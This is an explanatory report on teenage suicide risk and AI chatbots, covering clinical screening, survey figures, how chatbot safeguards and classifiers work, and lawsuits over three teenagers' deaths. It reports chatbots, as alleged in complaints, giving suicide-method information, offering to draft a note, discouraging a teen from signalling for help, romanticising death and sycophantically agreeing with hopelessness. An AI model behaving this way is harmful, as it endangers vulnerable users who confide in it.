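# Adolescent suicide risk and AI chatbots, and how companies can detect and refuse encouragement

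## What are suicidal ideation, self-harm and a chatbot's safeguards?

If you are thinking about suicide, or worried about someone who may be, you can call or text 988 in the United States at any hour; findahelpline.com lists helplines in other countries.

AI chatbots are programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, help with many kinds of tasks. Companion chatbots act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Teenagers use both, and some of them tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Families have sued AI companies over deaths that followed such conversations. Much of the dispute concerns suicide encouragement, meaning text that endorses, romanticises, assists or urges suicide or self-harm, whether a person or a chatbot writes it. Companies have built safeguards to keep their chatbots from producing such text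 and to detect when a user is in danger. How much these safeguards can achieve depends partly on the software and partly on facts about suicide that clinicians knew before chatbots existed.

### The clinical terms

Suicidal ideation means thinking about suicide. In its passive form, a person wishes to be dead or not to wake up, but does not think of acting on the wish. In its active form, the person thinks about ending their own life and may make a plan. Intent (the person means to act), preparatory behaviour (the person has taken a step towards acting) and an attempt all go beyond ideation. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) describe roughly this range in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. They add that a person can move towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within a single conversation.

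Self-harm is deliberate injury to one's own body, with or without a wish to die. Clinicians call it non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI) when there is no wish to die. A person may injure themselves to relieve acute emotional pain or to communicate distress. NSSI and suicidal thoughts often occur in the same people, and a history of NSSI is one of the more reliable signs of later suicide risk, but the two call for somewhat different help. Dialectical behaviour therapy has some of the best evidence for reducing both NSSI and suicide attempts. In this therapy, a therapist teaches a person who self-harms other ways to get through painful emotions. For suicidal thoughts, the therapist may also work with the patient on a safety plan, which is a written list of warning signs, coping strategies and people to contact. Intent is hard to read from text alone, which is one reason Saltz and Leibowicz discuss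 NSSI and suicidal thoughts together, even though they think detailed guidance for chatbots should separate them.

### How many adolescents are affected

Most of what is known about suicidal thoughts among American adolescents comes from two federal surveys. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, surveys a nationally representative sample of high school students every two years (CDC, *Youth Health in Focus*, 2026). The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) surveys people aged 12 and over every year, and had more than 60,000 respondents in 2025. The table compares the 2025 results from the CDC's *Mental Health and Suicide Risks* (2026) with those from SAMHSA (2026).

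| In the past year | High school students (CDC) | Ages 12 to 17 (SAMHSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously considered suicide | 14% | 10.3% (2.6 million) |
| Made a plan | 12% | 5.1% (1.3 million) |
| Attempted suicide | 6% | 2.9% (738,000) |
| Needed treatment for an injury from an attempt | 1% | no figure |
| Engaged in NSSI | no figure | 11.2% (2.8 million) |

The CDC's figure for attempts is twice SAMHSA's. Age explains some of the gap, since SAMHSA's group includes 12- and 13-year-olds. The setting may explain more, since students answer the CDC's questions at school and SAMHSA reaches people at home. These percentages are best read as approximate. The NSSI figure, the first that SAMHSA has published for this age group, may well be too low, because a further 2.9% of adolescents were unsure whether they had harmed themselves in this way and 5.6% did not want to answer.

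Both surveys show improvement since the pandemic. Among high school students, the share who had seriously considered suicide rose from 18% in 2015 to 22% in 2021, then fell to 20% in 2023 and 14% in 2025. The share who had attempted suicide rose from 9% to 10%, then fell to 6%. The CDC classes both measures as unchanged over the ten years, presumably because the rise and the fall offset each other. SAMHSA (2025) likewise reported that serious thoughts of suicide among 12- to 17-year-olds fell from 12.9% in 2021 to 10.1% in 2024. The 2025 figure was 0.2 points higher, but a one-year change that small is weak evidence of a trend. Teenagers took up chatbots during these years. Too much else changed for national totals to show whether chatbots helped or harmed, but anyone who argues that they increased suicidal thinking across a whole generation would have to explain these declines.

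Deaths are far rarer. *U.S.A. Suicide* (Drapeau and McIntosh, 2026), a data sheet for the National Council for Suicide Prevention, counts 487 suicides among children aged 10 to 14 and 2,106 among adolescents aged 15 to 19 in 2024, or 2.3 and 9.4 per 100,000. Children's Safety Network's *Suicide Deaths* (2026) ranks suicide as the third leading cause of death between the ages of 10 and 19, after unintentional injury and homicide. Deaths, too, have fallen in recent years. *5 Key Facts on Adolescent Mental Health and Substance Use Disorders* (Panchal, 2026), an analysis for the health policy organisation KFF, counts 1,750 deaths in a narrower age band in the peak year of 2018, 1,555 in 2023 and 1,478 in 2024. Panchal cautions that official records may class some suicides as accidents.

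Differences between girls and boys matter for spotting suicide risk. In the CDC survey, 18% of female students had seriously considered suicide, compared with 11% of male students, and 8% had attempted it, compared with 5%. Yet more adolescent boys than girls die by suicide, as Panchal notes.

Many suicide attempts lead to a hospital visit. The American Hospital Association's *CDC finds ED visits for suspected suicide attempts highest among adolescents* reports a CDC finding that 12- to 17-year-olds made about a quarter of all emergency department visits for suspected attempts between 2021 and 2025. Suspected attempts accounted for 82 of every 10,000 emergency department visits in that age group.

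### How clinicians screen, and why they cannot predict a death

Clinicians find out about suicidal thoughts mainly by asking. For young patients in the United States a common tool is the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), which the National Institute of Mental Health developed. A nurse puts four yes-or-no questions to the patient:

- whether, in the past few weeks, they have wished they were dead
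- whether, in the past few weeks, they have felt that they or their family would be better off if they were dead
- whether, in the past week, they have had thoughts of suicide
- whether they have ever attempted suicide

A "yes" to any of these leads to a fifth question, about whether the patient is having thoughts of suicide right now. If the answer is "yes", the patient needs a full safety evaluation immediately, and staff do not leave them alone. If it is "no", a clinician still briefly assesses the patient before they go home.

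The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale measures how far along the range a person is. In its short screening version, the clinician first asks whether the person has wished to be dead, then whether they have had any thoughts of suicide. If they have, the clinician asks whether they have thought about how, had some intention of acting, or worked out a plan that they intend to carry out. The last question, which everyone gets, is about suicidal behaviour, meaning anything the person has done, started or prepared to do, ever and in the past three months. Saltz and Leibowicz think the scale is valuable mainly because it gives different providers a common language. One clinician can tell another that a patient has active thoughts without intent, and both will understand the same thing.

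Such tools pick out people who need a closer look. Judging their risk then means combining many signals. Some are in the person's words and can be indirect, such as talk of being a burden on others or of belonging nowhere. Others are in the person's circumstances, such as a recent loss, isolation, trauma or access to lethal means. Past behaviour, above all an earlier attempt, is the strongest predictor. Protective factors also count. A depressed teenager with close friends, good care and reasons for living may be much safer than you would expect from their risk factors alone.

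Even with all this information, nobody can confidently predict which individual will die. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Suicide is rarer still among adolescents in general. For each suicide death at ages 10 to 19 in 2024, SAMHSA counted about a thousand adolescents aged 12 to 17 who seriously considered suicide and nearly 300 who attempted it. The ratios would be higher if the deaths covered only ages 12 to 17.

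Clinicians may also give a low-risk rating to a patient who has kept quiet about suicidal thoughts and may soon act on them. They may rate someone as high-risk who is no longer in acute distress, and the resulting treatment, such as an involuntary hospital stay, may harm that patient. For these reasons, some in the field doubt that clinicians should sort people into risk levels at all.

A chatbot has less information than the clinician. It usually has no record of earlier attempts, which are the best predictor there is, and it cannot see the person's face or call a parent to check. It therefore should not be expected to predict who will die. A more realistic aim is to recognise when a user is expressing suicidal thoughts. The great majority of those users will survive, so the chatbot's response has to be good for them as well.

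### How a chatbot reply comes about, and where the safeguards sit

Every chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. When a user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, including the new message. The model then generates a reply in small pieces, computing each one from all the text before it. By default, the model uses only this text. A user's age or history affects the reply only if it appears there, or if the company adds it from the account or from a memory feature that carries notes over from earlier chats.

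A company can intervene at several points. Saltz and Leibowicz group these into three layers: model, product and policy. Dividing them into five makes the tests and lawsuits easier to follow.

After training a model on general text, developers adjust it with examples and ratings of good and bad replies. This second stage makes the model tend to refuse harmful requests and answer distress with care. Before release, testers try to provoke bad replies, which is called red-teaming. Because training produces only a tendency, the same model can handle one message well and a similar one badly. People who rate replies also tend to favour agreeable ones, so training can teach a model to agree with users, and it may then go along with a user's hopelessness.

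The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It may include an instruction to offer a helpline number when someone mentions suicide. On a companion app, it also describes the character the model plays. A company can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon without retraining the model. But the model processes the prompt as part of its input text and does not always follow it.

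A **classifier** is a model that sorts text into categories or scores it, and here it runs separately from the chatbot. An input classifier checks the user's messages for signs of risk. An output classifier checks the chatbot's replies for encouragement of suicide and can block a reply that training failed to prevent. Meta offers developers a classifier, Llama Guard, with a category for suicide and self-harm.

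**The product screen**, the app around the model, can show a banner, a button that dials a helpline, or an age check, whatever the model produces. For example, Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm triggers a crisis banner in Claude. Saltz and Leibowicz compared companies in February 2026 and found that if a prompt looked very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Google's Gemini redirected users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. This is close to a hard stop, a fixed refusal that gives a helpline number and ends the exchange. They found that OpenAI's ChatGPT continued the conversation, offering simple calming exercises alongside the hotline.

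**Company policy.** Company staff write the rules that the other layers apply. They decide what the chatbot may discuss, what human reviewers do with a flagged conversation, and when to contact a parent or an emergency service.

A single company does not always control all five layers. A firm that makes a companion app can rent a model that a large AI developer has trained, then write the system prompt and design the screen itself. Developers who build on Meta's models choose whether to switch on the blocking and banners. This split makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong, and it affects how test results should be interpreted. A researcher who sends messages straight to a model through a programming interface may bypass the consumer app's classifiers and banners. A researcher who uses the finished app tests every layer at once and often cannot tell which one produced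 the result.

Safeguards also differ in how much they check. Some check one message at a time, while others check the whole conversation, several sessions, or the account and its history. A message that looks harmless alone can suggest suicide risk if the user has just spent an hour talking about being a burden.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Any screening method, whether a nurse's questions or a classifier, makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a flag where there is no risk, as when a student asks for help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* and gets a crisis message. A false negative is a missed case, as when a teenager hints at suicide while doing homework and the chatbot just keeps helping with the assignment.

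Two measures describe how often each mistake happens. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the method catches, so high sensitivity means few false negatives. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone, so high specificity means that few harmless cases set off a false alarm. Both figures are needed to judge a method, because a classifier that flagged every message would be useless despite its perfect sensitivity.

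Most classifiers produce a score, and the company picks the threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. Real cases are rare among the messages people send to a chatbot, so even a classifier with high specificity can raise more false alarms than true ones.

Deaths are too few to serve as test cases for a classifier, and companies seldom learn of them, so researchers commonly have clinicians label the messages that express suicidal thoughts. A classifier with high sensitivity on such a test flags most of the messages the clinicians labeled. This doesn't show how well it would identify the teenagers who go on to attempt suicide, which is much harder to test.

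## What do the reported deaths and lawsuits show?

Tests on labelled messages leave out what happened to the people who wrote them. Lawsuits have followed a teenager's death, after parents found conversations with a chatbot on a phone or computer and took them to lawyers. Three such cases, over deaths in 2024, 2025 and 2026, involve a companion chatbot and a general-purpose one.

Most of what the public knows about these conversations comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The plaintiff's lawyers choose the exchanges from the logs that help their case, and they still have to prove what they allege.

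### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For most of the previous year he had used Character.AI, an app where companion chatbots play fictional characters, and he had grown attached to one of them. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, filed a federal lawsuit against the app's maker, Character Technologies, as well as its founders and Google.

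Published extracts from the logs contain several exchanges about suicide, in which the character's responses were inconsistent. In one, the character told Sewell not to hurt himself. In another, according to the complaint, he expressed doubts about a plan and the character dismissed them. Their last exchange did not mention suicide. He wrote that he would come home to the character, and it urged him to. Out of context, that reply reads as affectionate role-play, and a safeguard that checks one message at a time would probably let it through.

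Garcia alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human, let them engage in sexual role-play with a child, and released the app without adequate protection for minors. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, parents in Texas also blamed the product's design in a separate suit that December, alleging that harmful replies to their 17-year-old son were inherent in it.

Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Google said that it had not designed or run the app. In May 2025 the judge rejected the free-speech defence at that stage and let most of the claims proceed. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the decision made no finding about Sewell's death. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and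 several other families, so no jury will weigh the full logs.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their law firm, Edelson PC, quotes his ChatGPT logs at length in the *First Amended Complaint*.

Adam first asked ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness and numbness, and he said that the thought of suicide calmed him when he was anxious. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people feel this way. The family's lawyers allege that from January it gave him information about suicide methods, and that in his last week it offered to draft a suicide note. In one exchange, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try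 to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested that their chat be the first place where someone saw him. This may be the most damaging exchange the lawyers quote, because Adam was describing a way to get someone to intervene and ChatGPT discouraged it.

The family blames the design of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Their lawyers list its memory of personal details, human-sounding empathy, tendency to agree with users and constant availability. They also cite two changes to OpenAI's written rules for its models. Early versions of ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. The lawyers allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced that refusal with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and not to leave the conversation. In February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

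Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. His lawyers attribute the increase to the February change. The timing fits, but if his distress was deepening, he might have written more under the old rules anyway.

#### What the moderation system flagged

OpenAI runs a classifier that gives messages and images a probability score for categories such as self-harm. The complaint contains these figures for Adam's conversations:

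- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.
- The classifier flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 scored above 90%.
- The flags increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- A photograph that Adam sent on the day he died, showing his preparations, scored 0%.

ChatGPT's memory also held the fact that he was 16. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on the service.

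The lawyers allege that none of this led OpenAI's systems to stop a conversation. They contrast this with how ChatGPT handles copyright, where it refuses requests for the full text of a recent book. They argue that OpenAI could have ended the dangerous conversations or sent them to human reviewers, and chose not to.

Of the 377 flagged messages, 196 scored 50% or less, and a company might reasonably set its threshold higher. The count of 1,275 presumably includes replies that named a suicide helpline, so it does not measure encouragement. Outside developers can run OpenAI's moderation classifier on any text, so lawyers could have produced such scores after the death. Only OpenAI's internal records can show what its live system computed at the time and whether any employee saw it.

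Even with those cautions, 23 messages above 90% from one account would be a strong signal. The photograph is a clear false negative. A system that also considered the preceding months of conversation would have had much more evidence.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the company's lawyers called Adam's death a tragedy and wrote that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. They said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had experienced risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. According to Storyboard18, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, the company also cited a history of depression and a medication that can worsen suicidal thoughts.

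The lawyers also counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or to people he trusted. They wrote that in his last weeks he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and been ignored. On their account, he was already in danger before he used ChatGPT.

Another defence is that the user misused the chatbot. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes OpenAI as saying that its usage policies "prohibit the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm". The company also cited its advice to users to check ChatGPT's answers elsewhere before relying on them.

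OpenAI also disputes the family's choice of quotations. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it objected that the original complaint contained "selective portions" of the chats that need more context, but it did not claim there that the quotations were false. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal, saying the material was sensitive. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

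Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming everyone else, including Adam, who had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a serious reason to question whether the chatbot caused his death. They are a much weaker excuse for particular replies, because suicide safeguards are meant for users who already have such thoughts. The argument that he misused the chatbot may carry legal weight, but a ban in the usage policies is not evidence that the safeguards worked.

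The referrals are harder to assess. A chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give harmful help in another, and OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. So the family's 377 flags and OpenAI's 100 referrals could both be accurate. The referrals support the company if ChatGPT gave them instead of the information Adam asked for, but they support the family if it gave them alongside that information. The totals don't show which it did, though the full transcripts could.

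The case is still pending in San Francisco Superior Court.

### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. A lawsuit was filed on his behalf on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list it among 13 complaints filed against OpenAI in two days.

Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) gives the family's account of what happened next. After he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and brought up existential ideas he had not asked about. In late March he expressed suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should end his life. The family alleges that ChatGPT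 did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. On 22 April he wrote that he wanted to set up posts that would go out on social media once he had died, and ChatGPT went along with the request.

His father, Charbel Habib, said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* that "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the Greek word for it, came up 32 times in three sessions. This is weak evidence, because a tutor explaining Aristotle would use the same words. An output classifier that checked each reply separately might not block any of them.

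The later messages are more explicit. A question about whether to end one's life is a clear sign of risk, and a request to prepare posts for after one's death suggests a plan. If the full logs match the family's account, ChatGPT failed to respond safely to plainly worded messages.

The lawyers in Mathias's case make a stronger causal claim than the Raines need to make. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents his family, describes him as a healthy boy with no history of mental health problems and says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. By this account, the chatbot led him into suicidal thinking, whereas Adam had suicidal thoughts years before he used the chatbot.

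The logs can help test part of this, since they show who raised death first and how the subject developed. The lack of a known history is harder to interpret, because some teenagers hide suicidal thoughts even from clinicians who ask, so a family and the police could miss them too. And the account of the police findings comes from the family's side.

The family also blames the chatbot's design. Matthew Bergman, one of their lawyers, says that companies chose emotional intimacy over safety. In the wider litigation, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would shield it from the stricter rules of product liability. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published before Mathias died, asked the public to reserve judgment on such cases and said they involve "many factors and circumstances that are often not reflected in the initial filings".

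OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after the Raines sued. Mathias had the conversations at issue later, in the months before April 2026. The controls depend on parents seeing a reason to use them, and Charbel Habib says his family was not worried about ChatGPT.

Tech Justice Law expected the case to join a group of similar suits in San Francisco, and the Focal now counts it among them.

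### How many private suits there are

The Focal reported 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 1 December 2026. California courts can assign similar cases to one judge, here Ethan Schulman, to handle their common questions together. Tech Justice Law says the coordination began on 3 February 2026. The families' lawyers told the court that month that they planned to file more lawsuits.

Some of the 33 lawsuits do not involve a death. Fortune (2025) reported on seven suits filed in November 2025 for six adults and one teenager. Four of the seven people had died by suicide. Two of the suits that Tech Justice Law announced in October 2026 concern adults who are recovering from psychosis that they allege ChatGPT caused.

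Few of the suits that have drawn press coverage are about minors. At least three suits against OpenAI involve them (Adam, Mathias, and Amaurie Lacey, the 17-year-old in the November group), and the full number may be higher. The count of 33 excludes the suits against Character Technologies, which are in other courts, and those by state attorneys general, eight of whom sued OpenAI on the same day as the Habib family.

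### What this evidence can prove

An authentic log of a single conversation can prove that a safeguard failed. If a teenager states a suicide plan and the chatbot helps with it, the training, the classifiers and the product screen all failed to stop the reply, however well they perform in other conversations.

Logs can also show who brought up suicide first, when the chatbot mentioned a helpline, and what it wrote next. To determine what the company knew, a court needs internal records, such as the scores from the time, the threshold for action, and any reviewers' notes. Plaintiffs can demand these records before trial in a process called discovery, which is one reason a case that continues may reveal more than one that settles early.

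Nobody can observe whether the teenager would have lived without the chatbot, but some evidence bears on the question. A reply that supplied dangerous information or talked him out of alerting his family could plausibly have made a difference, especially if it came shortly before his death. The chatbot's share is harder to isolate if he had long-standing suicidal thoughts, faced other pressures or had other sources of the same information. Suicide usually has several causes, so the chatbot may have contributed even if he was already at risk, though a terrible reply was not necessarily decisive.

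The logs also cover only the parts of a teenager's life that the teenager chose to type about. When OpenAI's lawyers write that people ignored Adam's cries for help, they are relying on what he told ChatGPT, and those people may remember it differently.

A jury only has to decide whether the plaintiffs have met a legal standard of proof. It could hold a company liable without believing that the chatbot was the only cause.

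Lawsuits also cannot show how often chatbots contribute to a death. OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. Among that many people, some will die by suicide after using ChatGPT even if it has no effect on them. A few dozen lawsuits therefore cannot show that users face a higher risk than other people.

The reported deaths and lawsuits cannot show that the risk is small, either. The Raines learned about Adam's conversations only because they searched his devices after he died. Other families may never look, or may find that the chats are gone. The court record also leaves out conversations in which a chatbot persuaded a teenager to call a helpline or wake a parent, because nobody sues over them. Measuring the overall effect requires studies that also include the many teenagers who talked to a chatbot about suicide and survived.

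## How many teenagers bring suicidal thoughts to chatbots, and does it harm or help them?

The surveys that come closest to counting teenagers who bring suicidal thoughts to chatbots measure how many use them for emotional support. That can include anything from an argument with a friend to a suicidal crisis. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users talk about suicide, but its estimate covers all ages. A figure for teenagers has to be estimated by combining the two sources.

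### Who uses chatbots for emotional support

Most American teenagers use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 online in September and October 2025, reaching them through their parents. It found that 64% use a chatbot at least sometimes and about three in ten use one daily. ChatGPT is by far the most widely used, at 59%. Only 9% use Character.AI, the companion app in Sewell Setzer's case, but the share is 14% in households earning less than $75,000 a year and 7% in richer ones.

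*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of teenagers in the same survey had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 54% who had used one for schoolwork. The share who get emotional support from chatbots is higher among adults under 30, at one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

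Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, asked people aged 12 to 21 if they had ever turned to generative AI for advice because they felt sad, angry or nervous. About one in eight said they had (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*). McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, put nearly the same question to a new sample, and nearly one in five said they had.

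Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children and families, has run two surveys. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) asked about AI companions. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) covers every kind of AI and includes children as young as 9.

| Survey | Sample | Use that the question described | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 aged 13 to 17, autumn 2025 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
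| Robb and Mann | 1,060 aged 13 to 17, spring 2025 | AI companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,058 aged 12 to 21, February and March 2025 | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 aged 12 to 21, November 2025 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 aged 9 to 17, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all |

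Question wording probably explains much of the spread in survey results. A teenager who asks ChatGPT how to phrase an apology to a friend has discussed a personal problem, but might not call it emotional support.

Robb and Mann found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion, which Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) called "mainstream teen behavior". That figure is higher than the 64% who told Pew that they use any chatbot. Robb and Mann counted ChatGPT and Claude as companions if teenagers used them that way. Education Week (2025) reported that Robb wondered whether some respondents had confused companions with ordinary chatbots. Their 12% figure for emotional support looks sounder, since it matches Pew's.

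RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the share of young people seeking advice from chatbots rose more than 40% in a year, though its two surveys were only about nine months apart. More people had tried it, but regular use did not grow. Those who sought advice at least monthly made up 8.6% of everyone in the first survey and 8.2% in the second. Among advice seekers alone, their share fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. The second questionnaire also added "stressed" to its list of feelings, which may have led more people to be counted. The frequency figures come from only 112 and 184 users, so I would not read much into a small difference between them.

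Under-18s account for most of the increase. The share rose from 22.2% to 24.1% among 18- to 21-year-olds, which implies that it roughly doubled among 12- to 17-year-olds, from about 8% to 16%. The second sample had fewer 12- to 14-year-olds, but that explains only a little of the change.

In the later RAND survey, 63.3% of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot had told nobody about it, and only 16.4% had told a parent, teacher, doctor or other trusted adult.

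Most children still would not turn to a chatbot first about feelings or personal problems. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 56% said they would first talk to a trusted adult, 32% to a friend, and 5% to a chatbot. Unhappy and lonely children were more likely to choose a chatbot. It was the first choice of 16% of those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, and of 14% of those who often felt lonely.

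### How many mention suicide

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that around 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. The same rate would give 1.35 million at the 900 million users OpenAI counted in February 2026.

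The 0.15% estimate covers suicidal planning and intent, so it may exclude users who express only passive ideation. OpenAI's second figure, 0.05%, includes ideation and implicit signs, but it is a share of all messages rather than of users.

The 1.2 million figure also covers a single week. Different people go through a crisis in different weeks, so the number of users who write about suicidal plans over a year must be much higher.

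The estimate could be too high as well. OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result substantially, and that a system has to accept some false positives to find most of the real cases. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users express a plan or intent, and that the classifier wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others. It would then produce about 1,000 false flags per million users, or two for every three real cases. A company can correct for this by having people check a sample of the flags. OpenAI did not explain in its post whether it did this, and it called the figure an initial estimate that may change materially.

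OpenAI did not break the 0.15% down by age, but the number of American teenagers can be roughly estimated. About 21 million people in the United States are aged 13 to 17, and Pew's results suggest that about 42% of them, or 9 million, use ChatGPT several times a week or more. If 0.15% of those showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be about 13,000 teenagers a week. The true number could easily be higher, because suicidal thoughts are more common at that age than among adults as a whole.

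A second estimate starts from SAMHSA's figure of 2.6 million Americans aged 12 to 17 who seriously considered suicide in the past year. If they used chatbots for emotional support at the same rate as other teenagers, 12%, about 310,000 of them would have done so, though not all would have mentioned suicide. Both estimates are calculations rather than measurements, but they are far larger than the handful of teenagers whose conversations have reached a court.

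### Do teenagers who use chatbots do worse?

In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for children who never used AI.

A cross-sectional survey like this one collects answers from each person only once, so it cannot show whether lonely children turn to AI, AI makes children lonelier, or something else, such as a move to a new school, causes both. Common Sense Media makes the same point about its own figures.

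Distress probably leads to chatbot use. In the 2026 RAND survey, 27.7% of the young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had also sought advice from a chatbot. Among the rest, the figure works out to about 17%. It is more likely that distress led young people to both physicians and chatbots than that chatbots sent them to the doctor.

This confounder (a hidden difference between the groups that distorts the comparison) can make a harmless chatbot look dangerous. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 teenagers have seriously considered suicide, and that chatbots have no effect on any of the 1,000. Suppose also that 22% of the teenagers who have considered suicide use a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 11% of the others. Then 22 of the 121 users (18%) have considered suicide, compared with 78 of the 879 non-users (9%). A survey would find suicidal thinking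 to be twice as common among users, even though chatbots had no effect.

The link between AI use and poor mental health also varies with why people use it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, found that the link is clearest when people use AI to meet social or emotional needs. In one study of young adults, those who used it for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning had less. This pattern could appear because distress leads people to seek emotional support from AI, or because emotional conversations do harm and homework does not, so it does little to show whether chatbots cause harm.

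One survey in the review asked directly about harm. Of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported this more often than older ones. If those rates are right, this has happened to millions of teenagers.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, in which 17% of the children who used chatbots had ever come across anything they felt was not OK or not meant for their age. Encouragement to self-harm should be a small part of that 17%. The two surveys covered different ages and asked different questions, and some teenagers may have counted a dark role-play or a clumsy question about self-harm as encouragement. Others may not have seen encouragement as inappropriate. I would take the 14.7% as a sign that such encouragement happens, but I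 wouldn't treat it as a rate until someone has checked such answers against chat logs.

### Studies that follow people over time

Nagata and colleagues describe a longitudinal study that questioned the same Chinese adolescents more than once, so it could show whether distress or chatbot use came first. Those with more anxiety and depression at the start were more likely to become dependent on AI later, but dependence on AI did not predict that their anxiety or depression would get worse. The teenagers' motives accounted for the link, as those in distress used AI to escape their feelings or to have some social contact.

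This is the best evidence so far on whether distress or chatbot use comes first, and it favours the view that distress leads to use. But it is only one study, and it measured anxiety, depression and dependence, not suicidal thoughts or attempts. An average can also hide harm to a few. If a chatbot slightly comforted a thousand lonely teenagers and pushed one towards suicide, the average would not show the harm.

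### Trials, cases and users' own accounts

A randomised trial would deal with the confounder, since chance would decide who uses the chatbot and distressed teenagers would end up in both groups. The experiments that Nagata and colleagues cite measured narrower effects. In some, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot (one that flatters and agrees too readily) left people more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to accept responsibility for it. In others, adolescents took more risks after an on-screen character encouraged them to, and fewer after one discouraged them. These experiments show that software can shift people's attitudes and choices within minutes, but not that it can make someone suicidal.

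Researchers have also tested AI tools built for therapy. These tools usually run under tight controls and clinical oversight, and Nagata and colleagues point out that they differ substantially from consumer chatbots. A good result for one of them is therefore weak evidence about how ChatGPT or a Character.AI character affects a teenager who uses it alone.

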